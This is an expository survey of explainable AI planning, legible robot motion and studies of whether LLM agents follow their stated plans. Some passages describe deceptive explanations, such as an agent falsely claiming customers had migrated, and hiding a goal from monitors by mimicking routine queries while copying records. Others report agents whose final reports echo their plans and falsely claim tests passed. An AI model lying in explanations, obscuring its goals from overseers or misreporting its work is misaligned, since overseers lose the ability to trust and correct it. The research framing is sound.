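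Model reconciliation also needs a model of the reviewer. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the software already has one, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also notes, and that it is in the same formal language as the planner's. They also assumed that the reviewer can find optimal plans as well as the planner can, but most administrators can't do this for 50,000 accounts. Even with an accurate model, the software may choose the wrong explanation. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory.

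Contrastive explanation doesn't need a model of the reviewer, because the reviewer proposes the alternative. But the planner and the reviewer must share a vocabulary. If the domain model doesn't include interface traffic, the planner can't turn the administrator's question about sparing accounts with recent traffic into a constraint.

A more serious problem is that model reconciliation brings the reviewer's model closer to the planner's, even when the planner's model is wrong. If both models contain the same mistake, as the administrator's and the agent's do in the account deletion example, the software finds no difference to explain.

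The colleague in customer support knows that account 7031 is active. If the planner's model contains `inactive 7031`, the software will offer that as a correction. The colleague could recognise it as false and stop the deletion, but a less confident colleague might assume the software was right and give up a correct belief. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a dialogue in which the human corrects the robot's model instead. For this to help with the deletion, the interface should present each correction with its source, as a claim the reviewer can dispute.

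### False explanations

Model reconciliation can also produce lies. The original method allows only corrections that are true in the planner's model. If a developer removes this restriction, the same search can return any statement that makes the plan look optimal to the reviewer.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a rescuer in a building after an earthquake, who takes a winding route because several piles of rubble block the direct one. A teammate with the old map asks why. Mentioning only one pile doesn't explain the route, so an honest answer has to list them all. The rescuer could instead falsely say that a door at the start of the direct route is blocked, which explains the route in one statement. A search for the shortest explanation would return the lie unless it were limited to true statements.

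The rescuer's lie may do little harm, but software could use the same method to manipulate people. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that tells its user white lies to encourage healthy eating. An agent seeking approval for the account deletion could falsely tell the support colleague that the 310 customers had already moved to new accounts, and the plan would make sense if the colleague believed this.

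The colleague can't detect such a lie from how well it explains the plan, because false corrections can make a plan look as sensible as true ones do. Software could compare each statement with the planner's model, which would catch statements that contradict the model but not errors in the model itself. To catch both, somebody has to check the statement against the world, for instance by looking for the new accounts in the database.

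Requiring every statement to be true doesn't prevent all deception either. In the corridor example, "A is blocked" is true, but it leaves the supervisor believing that C is locked. An explainer could choose the shorter explanation because it relies on that mistake. A minimally monotonic explanation offers some protection, since it must still work after the supervisor learns about the door.

### Using language models to explain plans

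Language models make these methods easier to use because people can ask questions in ordinary language. The more carefully designed systems use a planner or solver to work out the answer and use the language model only for translation.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system of this kind for choosing between goals that can't all be met. Suppose a parent plans to take the children to a match and asks how to find time to cook dinner. The system handles the question like this:

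1. A language model translates it into a formal question about the goal of cooking.
2. The software works out which goals the parent would have to give up. Here it is the match.
3. A language model turns the result into a sentence, such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The researchers gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth points. The language-model version was used by 66 people, while the other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. The language-model group rated the explanations as more helpful, but its average score wasn't significantly higher (20.8 points compared with 20.5, out of a possible 27).

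Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. Most of the errors led it to ask for unnecessary clarification or to answer without the planning software when it should have consulted it. The system also shows users how it understood a question before answering, so they can notice some mistakes. But the researchers didn't measure whether the final sentences matched the computed answers, and the system could still explain a correct result incorrectly.

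Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, use a solver to find the reasons as well as the answer. One of their examples is a plan for a six-semester degree. A student asks why an introductory programming course isn't in semester 4. The solver adds that requirement, along with a rule that the new plan must be at least as good as the original, and finds that no plan satisfies both. It then looks for a small set of rules that conflict, from which it can't remove any rule without resolving the conflict:

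- The introductory course must come before either of two later courses, which the university offers only in spring.
- The student must take one of those courses before a compulsory course on operating systems, which the university offers only in autumn.

Semester 4 is in spring, so the later course would have to wait until semester 6 and the compulsory course until semester 7, after the degree has ended. The software links the conflicting rules in a graph, labels each with a sentence from a template, and passes the graph to a language model, which writes the explanation. The explanation gives the student the kind of reason that the comparison of rover plans lacked.

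If the solver finds a plan that satisfies the student's request, the alternative is at least as good as the original and there is no conflict to explain. This check matters because a language model working alone may claim that an alternative is impossible when it isn't. Lera-Leri and colleagues found that giving the language model the graph led to more relevant reasons and fewer errors. The graph didn't guarantee a correct explanation, since the language model still writes the final text.

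A system that explains the account deletion could therefore show the computed result next to the language model's wording. If the administrator asked about keeping accounts with recent traffic, the screen would show 4,120 deletions in the original plan and 3,810 in the alternative. If the model wrote that the alternative changed nothing, the administrator could see from these numbers that it was wrong.

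## Legible and predictable motion

People who work beside a robot often have no plan to read, so they must infer its next action from its movements. If a movement would puzzle them, the robot can move differently, or it can change their understanding of the situation by explaining the movement.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the goal expects, and legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and confidently.

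Suppose a robot and a person are clearing the last two cups from a table, and the robot reaches for the cup on the right. If the person already knows which cup the robot will take, they expect the arm to go straight there. Otherwise, they may be unsure at first, because the start of a straight reach could lead to either cup. If the arm swings out to the right first, the person can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for and pick up the other one.

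### The goal-inference formula

The mathematics assumes that the onlooker expects the robot to be efficient. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and the probability of a path given a goal G falls exponentially with that cost:

P(path | G) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is therefore the one with the lowest cost. Bayes' rule turns the probability of a path given a goal into the probability of a goal given the path so far. Let V(x, G) be the lowest cost of getting from point x to goal G. If the robot started at s and has reached q at a cost of C, then:

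P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(V(s, G) − C − V(q, G)) / Z

P(G) is the probability the onlooker assigned to goal G before the robot moved, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The exponent is zero if the robot has wasted no effort on the way to G, and it becomes more negative as the detour grows.

In the table example, let the cost be distance. The robot's gripper starts 10 units from each cup, the cups are about 4 units apart, and the onlooker initially thinks both are equally likely targets. The starting distance and the distance travelled are the same for both cups, so they cancel, and only the remaining distance to each cup matters.

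1. The gripper travels 4 units straight towards the right cup. It is then 6.0 units from the right cup and 6.5 from the left, so the probability of the right cup is e^−6.0 / (e^−6.0 + e^−6.5), or about 0.62.
2. Suppose the gripper instead travels 4 units in a direction about 17 degrees further to the right. The remaining distances are 6.3 and 7.4, and the probability is about 0.75.

The second path has a length of 10.3 instead of 10, so the robot travels 3% further to make its goal clearer. The onlooker's earlier beliefs also affect the probabilities, which would be 0.35 and 0.50 if the onlooker had initially thought the left cup three times as likely.

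Dragan and colleagues score a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still measures legibility in much the same way.

The software in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise its legibility score. The closer together the goals are, the more the path has to bend. But if there are three goals in a row and the robot is heading for the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest an outer goal. With an obstacle nearby, the software moved the path closer to it than people would expect, to show which goal the robot was heading for.

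### When exaggeration goes too far

Dragan and Srinivasa found that when there are two possible goals, the legibility score keeps rising as the path bends further away from the wrong goal. They suspected that exaggerated bends would confuse real people, so they capped the path's cost and tested different caps.

In the main experiment, 297 people each watched one of seven 28-second videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. One video showed the most predictable path, and the other six showed legible paths with caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Participants stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. Every path with a cap of 20 or more did significantly better than the predictable one. The average score was highest at a cap of 40 and didn't fall significantly at higher caps.

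But when the exaggeration was extreme, people tended either to guess near the start or to wait until the end, a pattern that the averages didn't show. This suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing, so the researchers showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to predict its goal. Participants were more often right, and more confident, with a cap of 40 than with the predictable path or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to think the robot was heading for neither goal.

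The formula divides all the probability among the listed goals, so it can't give "neither" as an answer. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds the possibility that the onlooker doesn't understand the robot at all, perhaps because it has malfunctioned. Under this hypothesis, every movement is equally likely, however inefficient.

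The table adds "something else" to the example of the cups. A cup's weight is 1 if the robot has made no detour on the way to it, and falls as the detour grows. The weight of "something else" is always 0.1, a number made up for this example.

| Direction of the first 4 units | Total length | Right cup, if only the cups are possible | Right cup, if "something else" is possible | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
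| Straight to the right cup | 10.0 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 17° further right | 10.3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 60° further right | 12.7 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The 60-degree path is the clearest of the three under the original formula, but the least clear once the onlooker allows for other explanations.

The surroundings can have a similar effect. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a manager watches an office robot that may be fetching coffee or mail. The robot takes a route from which it can no longer reach the mail. If those were the only two possibilities, the manager could conclude that it is fetching coffee. But the route also leads towards some rubbish, so the manager may think the robot is going to empty the bin.

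Newer systems make the amount of exaggeration adjustable. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) does this with a generative model, though only in simulated reaching tasks without human participants. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) also accounts for how ambiguous the scene is.

### Passing a robot in a hallway

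A robot can also communicate something other than what people need to know. For example, someone walking towards it in a hallway can usually see where it is going, but needs to know which side it will pass on.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth past a robot in a hallway 2 metres wide. The robot ran five versions of its software with each person. The researchers measured how early the person and the robot were securely on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, counting back from the moment they were closest.

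| What the robot's movement signalled | Time before closest approach | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging | 1.63 seconds | 5.75 |
| Passing side, chosen by predicting the person's side | 1.16 seconds | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 seconds | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 seconds | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 seconds | 4.62 |

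Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing. In a hallway, the efficient path to one end is also the most legible, so the robot drove straight ahead. Participants complained that it "ignored my location".

Signalling a side helped even when the robot chose the side at random, so the benefit didn't come only from following people's usual habits. But the robot also did more of the avoiding when it signalled, which may explain some of the benefit. The researchers chose the timing measure after the experiment, because participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot wanted to go didn't differ significantly.

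Another 45 people did the task while listening to a recording and answering questions on a phone. The two versions that adapted to the person still settled the passing side earlier (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 without signalling). These distracted participants' ratings of the versions didn't differ significantly, so people may benefit from legible motion without noticing it.

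### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

Planning researchers have applied these ideas to sequences of actions, such as the steps of a delivery. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish three properties:

- A plan is explicable if it is close to what the observer expects for a known goal.
- It is predictable if the actions so far leave few ways for it to continue.
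- It is legible if the actions so far fit few possible goals.

This use of "predictable" is narrower than the one in robotics, where predictable motion is closer to what planning researchers call explicable. If a robot can take either of two equally short routes, both are explicable, but an observer can't predict which it will take. If it makes a strange detour into a passage with only one exit, the rest of its route becomes predictable, but the detour is still inexplicable.

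*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) tested explicability with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones. The plan that required the least effort sometimes used extra moves to avoid lifting a heavy block, which looked wasteful to anyone who didn't know about the weights. The researchers trained software to predict which actions people would find sensible, and used it to choose more explicable plans.

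Thirteen people then watched videos of both kinds of plan for eight towers. They could see how 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans contributed to the tower, compared with 77.8% in the lowest-cost plans. For ease of understanding, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 and the lowest-cost plans 6.92. The researchers had picked towers for which the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

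The robot made its plans explicable by acting as if the heavy blocks were light, so a plan can be explicable because it fits an observer's mistaken belief. The account deletion is highly explicable to the administrator, who shares the agent's mistake. A plan that checked the interface traffic first would be better, but it might surprise the administrator more.

Legibility also applies to an agent's actions. If an agent starts by selecting accounts with old login dates, someone watching the log can't tell whether it will delete the accounts or email their owners. If it then backs up the accounts, the observer has more reason to expect deletion.

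*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) automates the choice of legible plans in PDDL. A standard planner produces up to 200 plans for the true goal. For each possible goal, a simulated observer compares the shortest plan with the shortest one that includes the actions seen so far. The software picks the plan that makes the true goal clearest on average, with an optional penalty for length. The table compares some of the chosen plans with the shortest ones.

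| Type of problem | Legibility score, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility score, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 times | 6.24 times | 1.24 times | 2.54 times |
| Logistics | 3.08 times | 3.21 times | 1.43 times | 1.17 times |
| Detecting intrusions | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times | 1.00 times |

Without a penalty, the software could raise the score by repeating loops of actions, much as a robot arm without limits swings further and further outwards. The test involved no people, who might well have thought that a robot repeating the same actions was broken.

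The software also has to account for what the observer knows. In an example from Persiani and Hellström, a rescue robot's commander has a map without obstacles. The robot chooses the route that would be easiest to understand on that map, even though this means driving over obstacles the commander can't see.

### Hiding a goal

A planner can use the same mathematics to hide a goal. If the gripper travels 4 units towards the midpoint between the cups, it is about 6.1 units from each, and the onlooker's probability for the right cup stays at 0.50. The total length is 10.1 units, so here the path that hides the goal is shorter than the one that makes it clear. If the gripper starts towards the left cup, the onlooker will probably infer the wrong goal.

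*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats hiding and revealing a goal as opposite versions of one problem. An agent hides its goal (goal obfuscation) by choosing actions consistent with both the true goal and a set number of decoys. It reveals its goal by choosing actions consistent with at most a set number of goals. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) combines the two in a plan that reveals the goal to one observer while hiding it from another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) does something similar for robot movement, using the formula for legibility.

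Hiding a goal can be legitimate, for example when a guard robot varies its route. But an agent could also use these methods to hide its goal from the people who monitor it. To copy customer records unnoticed, it could begin with the same queries as a routine monthly report, so the log would look normal until late in the task.

### What carries over to written plans

As with motion, the written plan a reader most expects isn't always the one that best reveals its purpose. The one-sentence deletion plan is roughly what the administrator expects to read, but the administrator can tell which of the two meanings of "unused" the agent is using only from the 310 active accounts. The plan would be clearer if it gave one of those accounts as an example: "This account has an old login date and made a request today. It will be deleted." To choose that example, the agent would have to know that the two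 meanings differ, just as a legible robot needs a list of the goals people might have in mind.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that helps someone carry out a task and has no goal of its own. The robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred from the user's commands, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. A written plan can likewise state how the agent has interpreted the request.

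Other parts of the theory don't transfer as well. Legible motion lets an onlooker recognise the goal early, but a reviewer can read a whole plan before anything happens. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that legibility matters most during execution, since the final state often reveals the goal. Legibility is therefore more useful to someone watching an agent's log than to someone approving its plan. An agent can also state its purpose in a sentence instead of taking a longer route to show it.

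The formula is harder to apply to office work, too. People generally expect a robot to take a short path, but Chakraborti and colleagues note that people's expectations about tasks vary much more. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between deleting an account and deactivating it, so software would first have to learn what a particular administrator expects.

Movement also gives some evidence that words don't. A gripper that has moved towards the right-hand cup is closer to it, whereas a robot can announce that it will pick up that cup and then take the left-hand one.

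## Whether agents do what their plans say

An agent can write that it will check an account's traffic before deleting the account, and then delete it without checking. Plan adherence is the degree to which an agent's actions match its stated plan. An agent adheres fully if it carries out every step in the planned order and does nothing else.

### Measuring adherence

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each of these. The paper's software first sorts every action into a phase, such as editing code or running a test. Let Φ be the set of planned phases, m the number of planned phases, and O the set of phases that occur in the run.

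- Coverage = |Φ ∩ O| / m, the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- Order = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m. The number iₖ is the position at which planned phase k first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest series of these numbers that keeps increasing, leaving some out if necessary.
- Fidelity = m / |Φ ∪ O|, which falls with each kind of unplanned phase.
- Overall score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

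Suppose a plan for the account deletion has four phases: check traffic, back up, delete, report. The agent backs up the accounts, deletes them, checks the traffic, erases the backups and reports. All four planned phases occur, so coverage is 1. Listed in the plan's order, they first occur at positions 3, 1, 2 and 5. The longest increasing series is 1, 2, 5, so the order score is 3/4. Erasing the backups was not in the plan, so fidelity is 4/5. The overall score is about 0.84.

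| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up, deletes, checks traffic, erases backups, reports | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Checks traffic, backs up, deletes, forgets to report | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The first run scores slightly higher than the second, even though it destroys the data of 310 active customers and the second only leaves out a message. The formulas give every phase the same weight. They also don't measure what happens within a phase, so an agent that checked the wrong traffic table could score a perfect 1.

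The scores depend on sorting actions into the correct phases. Liu and colleagues had two people label 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the software's (a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Sorting free text is harder. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) used software to infer agents' decisions from their written reasoning. The agents' actions contradicted the inferred decisions in 26.4% of cases for one model and 22.0% for another. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Without the tag, the software had often mistaken an option that the agent mentioned and then rejected for its decision.

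### Agreement and control

A high score shows that an agent's actions match its plan, but not that a different plan would have led to different actions. For example, almost any coding agent will look for a bug before fixing it, whether or not its plan says to.

Someone who uses a plan only to predict what an agent will do needs the agent's behaviour to match the plan. Someone who edits the plan also needs the agent to follow the changes. For example, an administrator might edit the deletion plan so that it selects accounts by traffic from any source instead of last login. If the agent would select the same 4,120 accounts regardless of the edit, the edit is useless, however closely the agent's behaviour matched the original plan.

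To test for control, a researcher has to change the plan. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, did this with 160 customer-service and office tasks in which the agent could usefully read either of two records first. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which record came first, and also ran the agent with no plan. For GPT-5.6 Luna on the retail tasks, the results were:

| Plan | Agent read record A first |
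|---|---|
| Read A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| Read B first | 0.3% |

Swapping the plans changed the agent's choice by 91 percentage points, which suggests that the agent was using them. Deleting the plan to read A first changed the choice by only 6 points, because the agent usually read A first by default. Across two models and three sets of tasks, swapping the plans changed the choice by 67 to 99 points, while deleting the A-first plan changed it by 6 to 24.

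Without a plan, the agents' choice could depend on something as trivial as the order of a list. In a follow-up that added Gemini 3.8 Flash, reversing a list of accounts lowered the share of agents that chose A without a plan by 63 to 98 percentage points. Swapping the plans still had an effect of 97 to 100 points in either order.

These experiments measured one early choice, and on the customer-service tasks a single sentence naming the priority worked about as well as a full plan. They therefore don't show that a later step, such as step 12 of a long plan, would control the agent's actions as much. The plans also didn't reliably make the agents more successful. When Li and colleagues let agents work through 40 complete tasks, in 1,080 runs, the plans changed success rates by between −19 and +8 percentage points and made no clear difference on the customer-service tasks.

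An agent can follow written text too closely. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents, built on two small Qwen models, that had to decide whether to move a file that might be locked. With their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file in the main test. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for an unlocked file. The agents moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases with one model and 41 of 104 with the other, although the record they were given still showed the lock. The replaced text was reasoning written just before the action, not a plan approved earlier, but an agent that treated plans the same way could delete active accounts because its plan described them as inactive, even if the traffic records in its prompt showed otherwise.

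A plan's influence may also fade as a task goes on. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed the same actions with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's internal states. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was about a quarter as large at the second action after the plan as at the first. In a less controlled test of Qwen3, the difference grew. The two histories differed in length, and the agent's later notes could repeat parts of the plan, so a smaller difference doesn't prove that the model had forgotten the plan.

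In their other experiment, the agent's success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0% when software dropped older messages to save space. Keeping the plan while dropping the rest didn't help (20.7%), probably because the agent also needed the record of what it had already seen and done. A coding agent that shortens a long conversation therefore can't rely on saving the approved plan alone.

### Good, bad and missing plans

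Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for coding agents, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. The standard plan given to the agent was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

The models departed from this plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest adherence. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. As a result, its failed runs had slightly higher adherence than its successful ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful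 runs had significantly higher adherence than failed ones.

The researchers then changed the plan in seven ways.

| Change to the plan | Main results |
|---|---|
| No plan at all | Agents still followed much of the usual workflow, but all four models fixed fewer bugs |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs; all four models fixed fewer |
| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini did much worse and DeepSeek-V3 slightly worse |
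| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 did worse; Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests, changed little |
| Summary added at the end | Little change, except that DeepSeek-R1 did much worse |
| Patch placed before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often complied; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four models fixed more bugs, although only DeepSeek-V3's adherence improved |

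Agreement between an agent's plan and its actions can be misleading. Even without a plan, Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases and GPT-5 mini went through most of them, so their adherence to the standard plan partly reflects habits from training. The DeepSeek models had weaker habits. When they had no plan, they mostly just found the code and patched it, and their success rates fell further.

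Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan is worse than no plan. One explanation is that a model without a plan falls back on a complete routine, while a plan that omits a phase discourages the model from carrying it out. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini did reproduce bugs less consistently when the plan left out reproduction than when they had no plan. But some of the harm came from formatting errors. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool requests in the wrong format in 349 runs, and the harness eventually stopped those runs.

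Adherence also dropped by an average of 13% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents spent much of their effort searching and patching repeatedly, and often did not reach validation. The comparison used only 31 bugs because it excluded those that none of the models could fix with the standard plan. If the pattern holds more widely, agents are most likely to skip their final checks on the hardest tasks, where mistakes are also most likely.

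### Making the executor follow the plan

In those experiments, the plan was only text in the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with executors that enforce a plan. The agents first chose a type of plan and wrote it, then worked in the ordinary loop, picking one action at a time. A run counted as keeping the plan's structure if every step that the software could check occurred in the planned order, even with extra actions in between.

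| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, but the lowest figure for those sets is 12.1%. Agents kept the structure of longer plans less often. On the household chores, they kept it for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

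Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a run fails if the agent misses a single step. An agent with an independent 85% chance of carrying out each step in its place would fully follow 44% of five-step plans and 20% of ten-step plans. It's also hard to tell whether a free-form run follows a plan. Two people who judged 100 household runs agreed on only 71 (a kappa of 0.35), and the software agreed with each of them about as weakly, so the measured percentages are rough.

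An enforcing executor uses an ordinary program to decide which step comes next, and the model works only on that step. Oota and colleagues built four:

- The predefined executor follows a fixed list and never revises it.
- The sequential executor carries out one step at a time and can rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- The hierarchical executor divides the task into smaller goals and assigns them to separate workers.
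- The search executor tries up to four plans from the same starting point and keeps the run that a language model judges best.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household chores rose from 48% in the ordinary loop to 92% with the best of these executors, and success on software bugs rose from 36% to 44%. The 92% came from the search executor, which had several attempts. Giving an agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge closed only part of the gap. The hierarchical executor reached 84% without repeated attempts, but the predefined one reached only 56%. Keeping the agent to its plan therefore probably mattered less than dividing the work well or being able to try something else.

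The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Mind2Web, with the same model, the best executor completed 5.7% of tasks, while the ordinary loop completed 3.8% with a plan and 5.8% without one. Models also didn't reliably choose the type of plan that worked best. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the type itself on the household chores, it succeeded 72% of the time.

Enforcing a plan can guarantee that the agent takes the steps in order, but not that it finishes them. On the household chores, agents with hierarchical plans completed every step in only 30% to 41% of tasks before reaching their limit on actions. Agents with the sequential executor completed all their steps, but they could rewrite those steps along the way, so the final plan might be very different from the one a reviewer had approved.

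Reading a plan also gave little indication of whether it would work. A language model scored the household plans for quality without seeing the outcomes, and its scores barely correlated with success (at most 0.18).

### Plan formats for web agents

The format of a plan may affect how well an executor can use it. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) gave web agents plans written as a list of subgoals, a narrative, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or a checklist of requirements. They used 158 WebArena tasks that agents without a separate planner had failed in all 25 attempts per task, five with each of five models.

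The best format varied with the model carrying out the plan. GPT-4.1 mini generally did well with narratives and Qwen 2.5 VL with checklists, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with several formats. The most successful combination was Gemini carrying out lists of subgoals written by GPT-4.1 mini, which solved 10.7% of the tasks at least once in five runs.

Most of the differences were small. When GPT-4.1 mini both planned and executed, it solved about eight tasks with a list or a narrative and seven with pseudocode or a checklist. Across all the planning methods, agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues attribute this to planning, but agents with plans made at least 180 attempts at each task, so some of the successes may have come from the extra attempts.

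The study measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they followed their plans, so an agent could have succeeded while ignoring its plan. The study suggests that the plan format that works best for the agent carrying it out may not be the easiest for a reviewer to read. A company could keep a version for each, but someone would have to check that the two match.

### Plans and reports in real coding sessions

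In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects rather than on benchmarks. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final report. They sorted the contents of all three into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands.

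The 2,646 sessions with a usable plan had a median of six planned steps and 59 actions. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of the planned steps, and 35.7% were either missing from the log or out of order. The six types are broad, so running any command could count as carrying out a plan to run the tests, which probably makes adherence look better than it was. Errors by the language model that extracted the plans had the opposite effect. In a check by hand, 19% of the steps it listed weren't in the agent's text.

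Agents also often wrote more than one plan. Some sessions had both a task list, typically written early, and later notes about the next few steps. The two matched poorly, so a developer who approved the task list might never have seen the plan the agent was using an hour later.

Developers later changed or removed the agent's code about equally often whether or not the agent had kept to its plan. The odds ratio was 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.35, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. This suggests many departures are harmless, at least by this measure. But the measure could miss a deleted database or a leaked password, because the developer might have no reason to change the code afterwards.

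The final reports mentioned about one in eleven of the agents' actions, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Some omission is reasonable, since a report with 59 entries would be too long. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. When an agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log more closely than the plan.

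Some of that pattern may come from how departure and drift are measured. A log with few types of action will tend to match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both scores. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found nearly the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but they didn't control for how varied the log was. The study doesn't show that agents intend to hide their departures, since a model may reuse the plan as an outline for its summary.

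The researchers also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but the measure proved unreliable. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, and a person judged 99 of the same claims. The model found support for 67% of those claims and the person for 36%, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.185). The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. There were still individual cases of false claims, such as a report that all tests had passed when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

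An agent's report that it "checked for traffic and deleted the unused accounts" could be a summary of its plan rather than of what it did, so an administrator who wants to know whether it checked the traffic should look for the query in the log.

An average like 27.7% may also combine steps that agents almost always carry out with steps that they almost never do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found this pattern in how coding agents follow developers' standing instructions. Agents complied with an average of 59.8% of the 2,053 testable instructions, but they tended to follow a given instruction either every time or never. In the WAYPOINT experiment, too, most of the commitments that agents ignored in plan mode concerned testing and final checks. A company could search its own logs for the kinds of step its agents usually skip, and have software enforce those.

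### When a departure voids an approval

Some departures from a plan improve the result. Each of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers examined, the standard plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, and the model then kept changing its patch without success, so skipping the test-writing phase would have been the right decision. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) uses the same measures of adherence and describes successful runs in which agents added useful tests that weren't in the plan.

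An approval no longer holds if the agent departs from the plan by doing something outside the limits the reviewer accepted, or by skipping something the reviewer relied on. Suppose the administrator approved a plan to check for traffic, back up at most 4,120 accounts, and delete those with no recent traffic.

| Departure | Does the approval still hold? |
|---|---|
| Backs up the accounts in a different order | Yes, because the effects are the same |
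| Runs a second traffic check before deleting | Yes, if it reads only the same records |
| Skips the traffic check | No, because the reviewer relied on it |
| Reads customers' payment histories | No, because the task doesn't need that data |
| Repeats the deletion every month | No, because the approval covered one run |

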